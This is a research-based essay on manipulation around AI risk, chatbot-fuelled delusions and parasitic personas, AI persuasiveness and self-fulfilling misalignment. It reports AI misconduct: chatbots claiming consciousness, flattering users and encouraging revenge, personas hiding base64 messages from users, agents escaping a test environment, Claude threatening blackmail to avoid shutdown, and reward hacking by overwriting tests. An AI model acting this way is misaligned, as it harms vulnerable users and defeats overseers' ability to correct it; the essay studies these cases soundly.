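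A man might tell a programmer about the basilisk and add that she can protect herself by working unpaid for his company. If he doesn't believe in the threat, he is tricking her. If he does believe in it, he is still using it to pressure her, because he benefits from her work and decides how much is enough to satisfy the AI. This is true even if he says that he doesn't control the AI and is only passing on a warning.

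Roko did nothing like this, and Bensinger found no example of anyone using the basilisk to raise money, so the most obviously manipulative use of the argument seems largely hypothetical. Roko's post could still have pressured readers without his intending it, especially by suggesting that even wondering about the threat might be dangerous.

A researcher who sincerely warns that AI may cause human extinction, and explains why she thinks so, isn't manipulating anybody, even if she is wrong and frightens her listeners. Fear is an appropriate response to a serious danger. But she could be just as sincere and still manipulate people, for example by quoting only the highest estimate of the risk she can find, or by telling a father that he is failing his children unless he donates.

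The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is useful if it is true, but unlike a flood forecast, it can affect the outcome. AI will arrive only if people build it, and they are more likely to do so if they expect others to. An executive who calls AI inevitable is partly predicting his own behaviour. If he knows that he and his competitors could stop, and presents the outcome as settled so that nobody will ask them to, he is tricking his audience. It would be more honest to say that his competitors would carry on if his company stopped. Listeners could then ask whether a law or a treaty would stop the competitors too.

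### What a listener can ask

A trick works only while the listener doesn't notice the flaw in the reason she is given, so it helps to ask how anyone would find out that the claim was false. Researchers can repeat a test in which an AI system seemed to deceive people, but no test available today provides evidence about the basilisk's threat. The claim that a future AI is inevitable can be partly checked, because people have held back from some technologies. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is confirmed to have done it. However, AI is far more profitable than cloning, so the comparison shows only that a technology can be possible without being inevitable.

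Readers can also ask who gains if people comply. A company may attract investors if they think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a charity may attract donations. But people who deny the danger can gain too, for instance by avoiding regulation. A smoke alarm salesman benefits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. If a speaker has something to gain, that is a reason to check his claims more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

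Pressure often takes the form of a penalty for doubt. The basilisk's torture exists only to make people comply, whereas someone who ignores a true flood warning may drown without anyone intending to punish her doubt. Human groups can also penalize doubt by treating a question as a sign of disloyalty or stupidity. They can do this even when their claim is true, so a listener who notices it has reason to discuss the claim with someone outside the group.

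Rushing people keeps them from checking an argument. Real emergencies also require haste, so a listener should compare the deadline with what the speaker wants her to do. She can sign a petition today and change her mind tomorrow, but if she gives away her savings, she may not be able to get them back. Even a speaker who expects dangerous AI within three years can let her spend a week reading the other side. If he says she must quit her job tonight, the danger he describes doesn't explain the hurry.

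### The charges each side makes

In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko accuses AI companies of using talk of doom to make their products seem inevitable. He was responding to two engineers at the AI company Anthropic who had written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. One of them put the chance at over 10 per cent within a decade. Burneko observes that most people who say such things keep building AI. He thinks they want the public to stop asking whether to build it and discuss only how. He calls this the basic trick of the basilisk, in which one future is also treated as fixed and people are told to adapt to it.

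The comparison fits the popular version of the basilisk better than Roko's, since Roko wanted people to change the plan. Burneko is right that a company can benefit from sounding resigned. But he also dismisses the danger by comparing today's AI to autocorrect, which was already a poor comparison when he wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but it does show that AI can act in ways autocorrect can't.

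The Wire Science asks why AI companies are themselves raising the alarm, or "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm they already do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) adds that talk of extinction draws investment into the industry at the expense of poorer countries. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, complained more broadly that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

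One reply is that some people have given up money, or expected to, in order to give their warnings. Jacob Coxon, one of the two engineers Burneko quotes, resigned from Anthropic, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he had left before his equity vested. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' shares. Nobody makes such sacrifices to advertise a product, so they are good evidence that the person is sincere. They are not good evidence that the person is right, since LaSota's friends also gave up careers and homes for what they believed. They are also weak evidence about the motives of the companies these people left.

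Those who stay may be sincere. A researcher may think that if she resigned, someone less careful would replace her. But people can use this reasoning to justify staying in almost any job, whatever the employer does. It would be more convincing if she said in advance what would make her leave.

Safety campaigners are accused of making a living from fear. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which depends on donations, and he and Yudkowsky sell the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most charities that warn about a disease could be accused of the same thing. Burneko's charge doesn't apply to Soares, because he doesn't sell AI and wants its development to stop. A donor should still ask what the institute does with the money, and what evidence would persuade Soares that the danger is smaller than he thinks.

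A more specific criticism applies to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They think AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because extinction fails to mobilise the public. One of their examples is the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a story like this makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. They then recommend using such stories "regardless of how common they may be".

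On the trickery account this is manipulation, because the campaigners would knowingly encourage a belief they think may be exaggerated. In their defence, the harm in the story is real, they publish their strategy openly, and the measures they hope for, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, could reduce both kinds of danger. But most people who see a campaign advertisement will never read the strategy. Campaigners could avoid the problem by telling the story and saying how rare such deaths appear to be.

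Promises of abundance can also put pressure on people. If AI will soon cure most diseases, anyone who wants to slow it down seems to be condemning patients to death. Roko's AI justified torture by the same reasoning, counting the lives lost to delay. The argument deserves an answer, because delay would lead to more deaths if the cures were coming. But the number of deaths depends on how likely the cures are, how much sooner they would arrive without the delay, and how likely a rushed AI is to kill people instead. An optimist who simply accuses critics of causing deaths has skipped these questions.

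### Do these messages change people's minds?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

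The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

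*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong. The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines in 2024, not how governments divide their time or foundations divide their money, which is where critics fear the distraction happens.

A talk can have a larger effect than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event where Soares summarised his book, Kestin put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9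 per cent. The change varied with how much they said they already knew.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates after an event of about an hour. This may be because they had the most to learn, but they were also the least able to notice a weak argument, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It had no control group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. Before the talk, their average estimate was already far above the 5 per cent median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. A fairer test would send similar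 newcomers to an equally good talk by a sceptic and see whether their estimates fell by as much.

People who already know the arguments seem much harder to persuade. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, 22 forecasters and AI experts spent weeks discussing why they disagreed. Neither the worried group nor the sceptics moved much towards the other. By the end, their median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent respectively. The discussions took place in 2023, so they don't show how the same people would judge more recent AI systems.

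Extinction is also an unpopular theme for a campaign. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which were the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. This method ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed people's beliefs or led anyone to sign a petition.

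Real events may be more persuasive than predictions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people reacted to scripts about AI. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Participants didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and economic growth in a rival script.

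Engagious reports no sample sizes or scores, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not have made the difference. But the result fits experiments in which AI systems argued people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the effect depended mainly on evidence, and that warning people of the attempt to persuade them did not detectably weaken it. This suggests that an honest campaigner need not hide that she is trying to persuade people.

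### Ignoring an argument you cannot refute

A listener who has asked all these questions may still not find the mistake in an argument. One crank historian after another had convinced Scott Alexander, who called the habit of declining to act on such arguments "epistemic learned helplessness". There is a good argument for this habit, even though it sounds like a refusal to think.

Suppose a woman hears an argument for something she thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being true. If arguments for true claims convince her 90 per cent of the time and arguments for false claims convince her 80 per cent of the time, then finding this one convincing should raise her estimate only to

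0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

In a field she knows well, false arguments might convince her only 9 per cent of the time. The same calculation then gives about 9 per cent. So it can be reasonable to follow an argument in her own profession and ignore an equally convincing one about superintelligence. Her reason for ignoring the second is that she can't trust her sense of having been convinced, not that the risk is small.

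Phil Goetz had made a related point in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, a 2009 LessWrong post. He noticed that adult converts are often more zealous than people who grew up in the same religion. Religious communities quietly agree to ignore some commandments, and a convert who learns the religion from scripture may not know which ones. Goetz thought that every culture contains dangerous ideas and illogical blind spots that stop people from acting on them. Someone who learns to reason more consistently may lose these blind spots while still holding the dangerous ideas.

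Many people would agree that saving more lives is better but would never conclude that a machine should torture donors to save them. A reader of Roko's post might, and *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* explains the danger in terms of logic. A person who believes P and becomes convinced that P implies Q must either accept Q or give up P. Even if P is the mistake, she may find it easier to accept Q if she has built her life around P.

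Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal. One commenter objected that people who convert as adults have chosen to do something drastic, so they were probably more zealous to begin with. Goetz's advice to distrust a conclusion that feels repulsive is also risky, because people have felt repelled by many things that were harmless or right. Goetz himself gives an example of harmful blind spots. Americans long professed that all people are equal while keeping slaves, and their blind spots kept them from following that belief to its conclusion and becoming abolitionists.

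People who ignore arguments therefore ignore true warnings along with false ones. This does the most harm when a danger is new, because custom and common sense offer no advice about it. If superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, a public that ignores every clever argument about the future will do nothing until something terrible happens, and may not act even then.

A listener can lessen this problem by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on her ability to judge the argument. She can find out whether the people giving the warning have made other predictions that came true, and whether experts with no stake agree with them. She can also prefer actions that would be worthwhile even if the argument were wrong. Testing AI systems before their release would catch ordinary faults even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, but giving money to appease the basilisk would protect her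 only if Roko's whole argument were correct.

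## Can chatbots draw people in with claims about AI's future?

The targets of Roko's AI had to imagine what it wanted because it could not send them messages, but a chatbot can make its own case and answer objections at any hour. In 2025 a growing number of people reported that a chatbot had told them it was waking up, that it had chosen them to free or protect it, or that they were among the first to see a new age of AI. These messages mostly rely on praise and affection instead of threats, but like the basilisk, they leave a person feeling obligated to an AI. Some people have spent months trying to fulfill that obligation.

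### From awakening to mission

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post by Adele Lopez (2025), gives the fullest description of the pattern. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who posted on behalf of an AI "persona", a character with its own name and manner that a chatbot keeps up in conversation. The vast majority of the cases she found began with GPT-4o, then a popular model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. She found almost none from before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The order of events varied, but a typical case went like this.

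1. After long conversations with the chatbot, the user announces that it has "awakened". Some users start with a "seed", a prompt that somebody else has posted to bring out such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the later GPT-5, and about half worked.
2. The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot has written about its own consciousness. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the persona may give the user a title such as "Flamebearer". Many of these relationships become romantic.
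3. The pair begin a project. They might start a forum, campaign for AI rights, or write plans for what should replace our civilisation. Some make a "spore", a file that lets the user revive the persona in another company's chatbot.
4. The user spreads seeds and manifestos as widely as possible, sometimes with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models. By now the chatbot is writing almost all of the user's posts.

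Lopez thinks these users are moved partly by concern for the AI and partly by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot has encouraged. She describes the mood as "a new era is dawning and we're special". One commenter thought "misguided altruism" described this better than "parasitism". Someone who believes a chatbot is a person in distress will naturally want to help it, as they might help a refugee.

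Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user and spreads. She thinks most of these personas qualify, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. When commenters asked for evidence of harm, she accepted that they might find her evidence inadequate and said she hoped to do more research. She also wrote that many cases seemed benign.

She had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Because she found people through their public posts, she could not have found a persona that told its user to keep quiet, or a user who lost interest after a week. So her sample can't show how often chatbots ask people to spread a message. She also thought that heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness and people interested in mysticism were especially likely to be affected, but she had no comparison group of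 unaffected GPT-4o users.

### What people and chatbots wrote in private

Public posts leave out most of the conversation that led to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came from a support group, and others answered a public appeal. The researchers had another AI model label each message. It labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings, and 37.5 per cent as telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were conscious, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be.

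The summaries of individual logs resemble Lopez's cases. One user discussing AI consciousness brought up articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the chatbot. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Another user was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. A third came to believe that AI was conscious, that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and that OpenAI's employees therefore had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In one exchange, a man threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take revenge with her beside him.

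A case Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in June 2025 follows most of the same stages. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets when he asked it about the idea that we live in a simulation. It told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false worlds to wake them from within. It also advised him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication and see less of other people. When he became suspicious, it said it had manipulated him and twelve others, and told him to expose what it had done. By the time Hill wrote about him, Torres believed he had to stop OpenAI from taking away a conscious AI's morality.

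The chatbot's confession was no more trustworthy than its flattery, and there is no evidence that the twelve others exist. The confession had much the same effect as the story about the Breakers, because it also gave Torres a special role in a secret struggle. This shows how hard it is to escape such a conversation by asking the chatbot whether it has been honest.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they can't say how common delusions are among people who talk to chatbots. They also can't say whether the 19 would have become ill anyway, because the study included no diagnoses or comparison group. Some of the 19 had also spoken to journalists, so the press reports and the study are not wholly independent evidence.

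The percentages may also be too high. When the researchers checked 280 randomly chosen messages, the AI model had marked a behaviour as present 49 times, but most human raters agreed in only 19 of those cases. The model also missed 6 cases. The examples are more convincing than the rates, because a short quotation is enough to show that a chatbot told someone they were in danger.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, and also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot are also more likely to invite a declaration of love and to keep talking afterward.

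### How many people are affected

The only large-scale figures come from OpenAI. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that about 560,000 people a week showed such signs. OpenAI warned that its estimates were rough.

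OpenAI's figure of half a million shows that a great many people with such symptoms talk to ChatGPT in any given week, so its replies to them matter. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of humanity, about 2.7 million of them would have it whether or not they used a chatbot. The figure also covers every kind of delusion, and OpenAI gives no separate number for people who believe that an AI has awakened or chosen them.

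OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. In automated tests of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 92 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent for the previous version, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard, and the test conversations may well have been harder than ordinary ones. Even so, by the company's own standard, a model it had already released to the public failed almost three-quarters of the time in these tests.

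### Do newer models still encourage delusions?

Outside researchers tested this on real conversations in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They used 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then did the same at the user's next message. The earlier replies in the conversation were always the original chatbot's, not those of the model being tested. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed the behaviour that the researchers had picked that excerpt to test.

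Four of the behaviours made up a "delusional" category: claiming to be conscious, talking about awakening or similar mystical themes, claiming abilities the chatbot doesn't have, and endorsing impossible beliefs.

| Model | Replies with the delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
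| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers selected conversations in which they had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those original replies but did much better when it answered the same messages again. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the 50.3 per cent in the repeat test, and the improvement is still large. Progress has not been steady, though, since GPT-4o did worse than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were also not reliably better than smaller ones from the same company.

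The test probably understates the problem for the heaviest users. The rate of delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages the researchers added to the conversation. With 350 more messages, a model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. The longest conversation in the original logs had more than 5,000 messages.

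However, every conversation in the test was already delusional, so the results show how readily a model joins in a delusion but not how often it would start one. The researchers also reached the models through the programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the public app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore compares the two, with research assistants pasting a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

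### How persuasive is AI in general?

AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each person rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

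Compared with the control group, ordinary people shifted other people's opinions by 4.7 points on average, and elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still shifted opinions more, by about 13 points. When the debaters came back after studying how the AI argued, they reached only 9.7.

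The AI seems to have won through quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people had almost no ability to tell which claims were false. This is worrying when a chatbot explains a new theory of consciousness to someone, because the theory may become more convincing with every page, whether or not any of it is true.

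AI could also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But these people had only one conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes. If someone talks to the same persona every day, the effect has no time to fade.

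Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy and gifts to charity, not beliefs about what an AI is or what it is owed. No experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can convince people that it is conscious or that they have a mission to protect it. In the headline experiments and the Harvard survey that measured beliefs about AI's dangers, people rather than chatbots supplied the arguments. Trying to give volunteers delusions would be unethical, but researchers could run a milder study. They could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that denies being conscious or to one that says the question is open, then ask what they believe and whether they would sign a petition for AI rights.

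In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI in two role-plays, each a text chat of at least two hours with a volunteer gatekeeper who was confident of never releasing it. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so nobody else can judge how he won. He may have found a powerful argument, worn the gatekeepers down, or pointed out that a victory would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. That last argument would work only in a game. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing would escape if they gave in, and five games with volunteers are too few to support a general conclusion. The role-plays do count against the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box. There is now much better evidence of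 how persuasive AI is, including example conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues have made public.

### Manipulation, mirroring or fiction

A chatbot might tell someone that it is awakening for at least three reasons. It might be manipulating them, that is, bypassing their judgement to achieve something. It might be reflecting their own ideas back at them. Or it might be continuing a familiar story, since its training text contains a lot of science fiction about machines that wake up.

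Much of the effect comes from chatbots mirroring their users. Lopez found a few personas that opposed the others' spiral mysticism, and these seemed to be copying their users' opinions. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests eight models in 800 simulated conversations, describes a gradual version of the same process. The user goes slightly further with each message, and the chatbot accepts each step, which becomes the starting point for the next.

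*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots influence their users or only mirror them, using logs from 19 of these users. It used a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was initially less than a quarter as strong, but it faded more slowly and was the larger one after about two turns. The chatbot's earlier messages also affected its own later ones, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns, and this was the largest influence once it had built up. Users therefore tended to start the delusional exchanges, which the chatbots then tended to prolong.

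This is the best evidence against pure mirroring in real conversations, though it relies on the order of the messages. If a delusional topic lasts for twenty messages, each side's messages will predict the other's even if neither influences the other. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can't prove causation. *DelusionEval* avoids this problem because every model received the same user messages. The models' rates of delusional replies ranged from 11 to 70 per cent, so the rate depends a good deal on how a company builds its model.

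If chatbots repeat fiction and mystical writing, that would explain why their personas sound so alike to users who don't know each other. Lopez compares the talk of spirals to a pattern Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of Claude talking freely to each other often drifted into spiritual language about unity and consciousness. No user was there to flatter or recruit, and as one commenter pointed out, Claude's training data was too old to include the wave of spiral posts. Both kinds of model may have drawn on the same older books and websites. Several users in the chat logs had also started by writing stories with the chatbot, and one came to believe that a fictional character was conscious.

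The case for manipulation depends mainly on how well the results served the personas. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days, after users campaigned for its return. Lopez was no longer sure that this was luck. She also found two personas exchanging messages in base64, a simple code that people can't read at a glance. The users passing the messages along therefore probably didn't know what was in them. When Lopez decoded them, she found commitments to preserve life and avoid violence.

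None of this requires a plan, since customers often complain when a company withdraws a product they love, secret codes between machines are common in fiction, and the personas' tendency to spread could come from selection alone. If chatbots produce thousands of personas and a few happen to ask their users to post about them, those few will be the ones that spread on Reddit, just as the chain letters that survive are the ones with instructions to copy them. *Persona Parasitology* considers what else we should expect if the comparison with parasites is right. In biology, a parasite that passes easily between hosts can often harm them and still spread, while one that depends on a single host does better if the host stays well. So personas that spread through public seeds should do more damage than those that stay with one person for years, but nobody has yet checked whether they do.

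Other observations could help separate the explanations. Researchers could have a believer, a sceptic and someone who just wants help with a spreadsheet each start the same conversation with a chatbot. If the chatbot is mirroring its users, only the believer should hear about an awakening. If it is repeating fiction, the claims should appear whenever the conversation starts to resemble a story, even when no one could act on them, and should be rarer in models trained on fewer such stories. A manipulative chatbot would push harder for projects that help its persona survive than for equally flattering ones that don't. It would also change its approach when the user refused, and hide what it was doing from anyone who might stop it.

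A company can be at fault even if its chatbot intends nothing. Users tend to like replies that praise them, so a company that trains a model to win their approval is likely to get one that flatters them. If the company doesn't check whether the flattery is true, it is careless in roughly the way Klenk regards as manipulative. The company also has evidence outsiders lack, because its records include users who never posted about their chatbot or came forward. Moore and colleagues have asked AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

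## Can writing about dangerous AI make AI systems more dangerous?

Some Reddit users in Lopez's study hoped that future AI models would learn from the manifestos they posted. That could happen, because companies train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. The same collections contain decades of stories and essays in which an AI deceives people, refuses to be switched off or takes over the world. If models learn how an AI behaves from these texts, people who warn about dangerous AI may be helping to create it.

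Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. To predict well, it has to learn how different characters tend to act. Post-training then teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant, but covers only some of the situations the assistant will meet. For example, it might read in an email that its owner will shut it down tonight. If nothing in post-training resembled this, the model may act the way AI characters usually do in stories.

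Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that "misaligned" AI systems, which act against what their makers intended, do so partly because they were trained on text that describes AI systems behaving this way. The usual source is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout. Turner has also called the idea still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

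### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens and each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out almost everything about AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, which removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which other AI models had written as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. In one set of documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well in similar situations.

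The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect carried over to them.

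| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The large drop in the last row shows that what a model reads about AI can change how it answers as an AI. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so 51 per cent does not show a preference for misbehaviour. The bad-AI documents also made no difference on the questions they did not match. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so we can't attribute the improvement to the removal of frightening stories.

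All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about good AIs. The model trained on documents about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added the documents about bad AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

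The effects of post-training may also wear off. In a forum post also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers reported that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates of misbehaviour.

### Documents that only describe cheating

Anthropic had already tested whether training a model on claims that it misbehaves would make it misbehave. In a preliminary report from January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might overwrite the test so that any program passes. They trained some models on 150 million tokens of synthetic documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often does such things, and others on documents claiming that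 it never does. Neither set of documents contained examples of the behaviour.

In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. The first set did not increase reward hacking in one of the other models, and the researchers could not explain why. In a smaller model, attempts to overwrite a test rose from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent.

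Realistic post-training brought test-overwriting back to about zero and removed nearly all the extra deception, though some milder effects remained. In a further experiment, the researchers gave models post-training that left almost no sign of reward-seeking, then put them in a simple setting that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude were much more likely to reason about how to get the reward. So the documents could still affect what a model learned later, after their effect on its behaviour seemed to have gone.

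### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* (2026) reports.

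The company's technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), is more cautious. It argues that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not prepared it to act alone with access to tools. In this account, Claude therefore treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, a pattern it had "most likely" learned from science fiction.

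In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI any name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had taught it how Claude behaves but had done less to change what it had learned about AIs in general. The researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, models that behaved better after training on the constitution documents still did so throughout later reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses.

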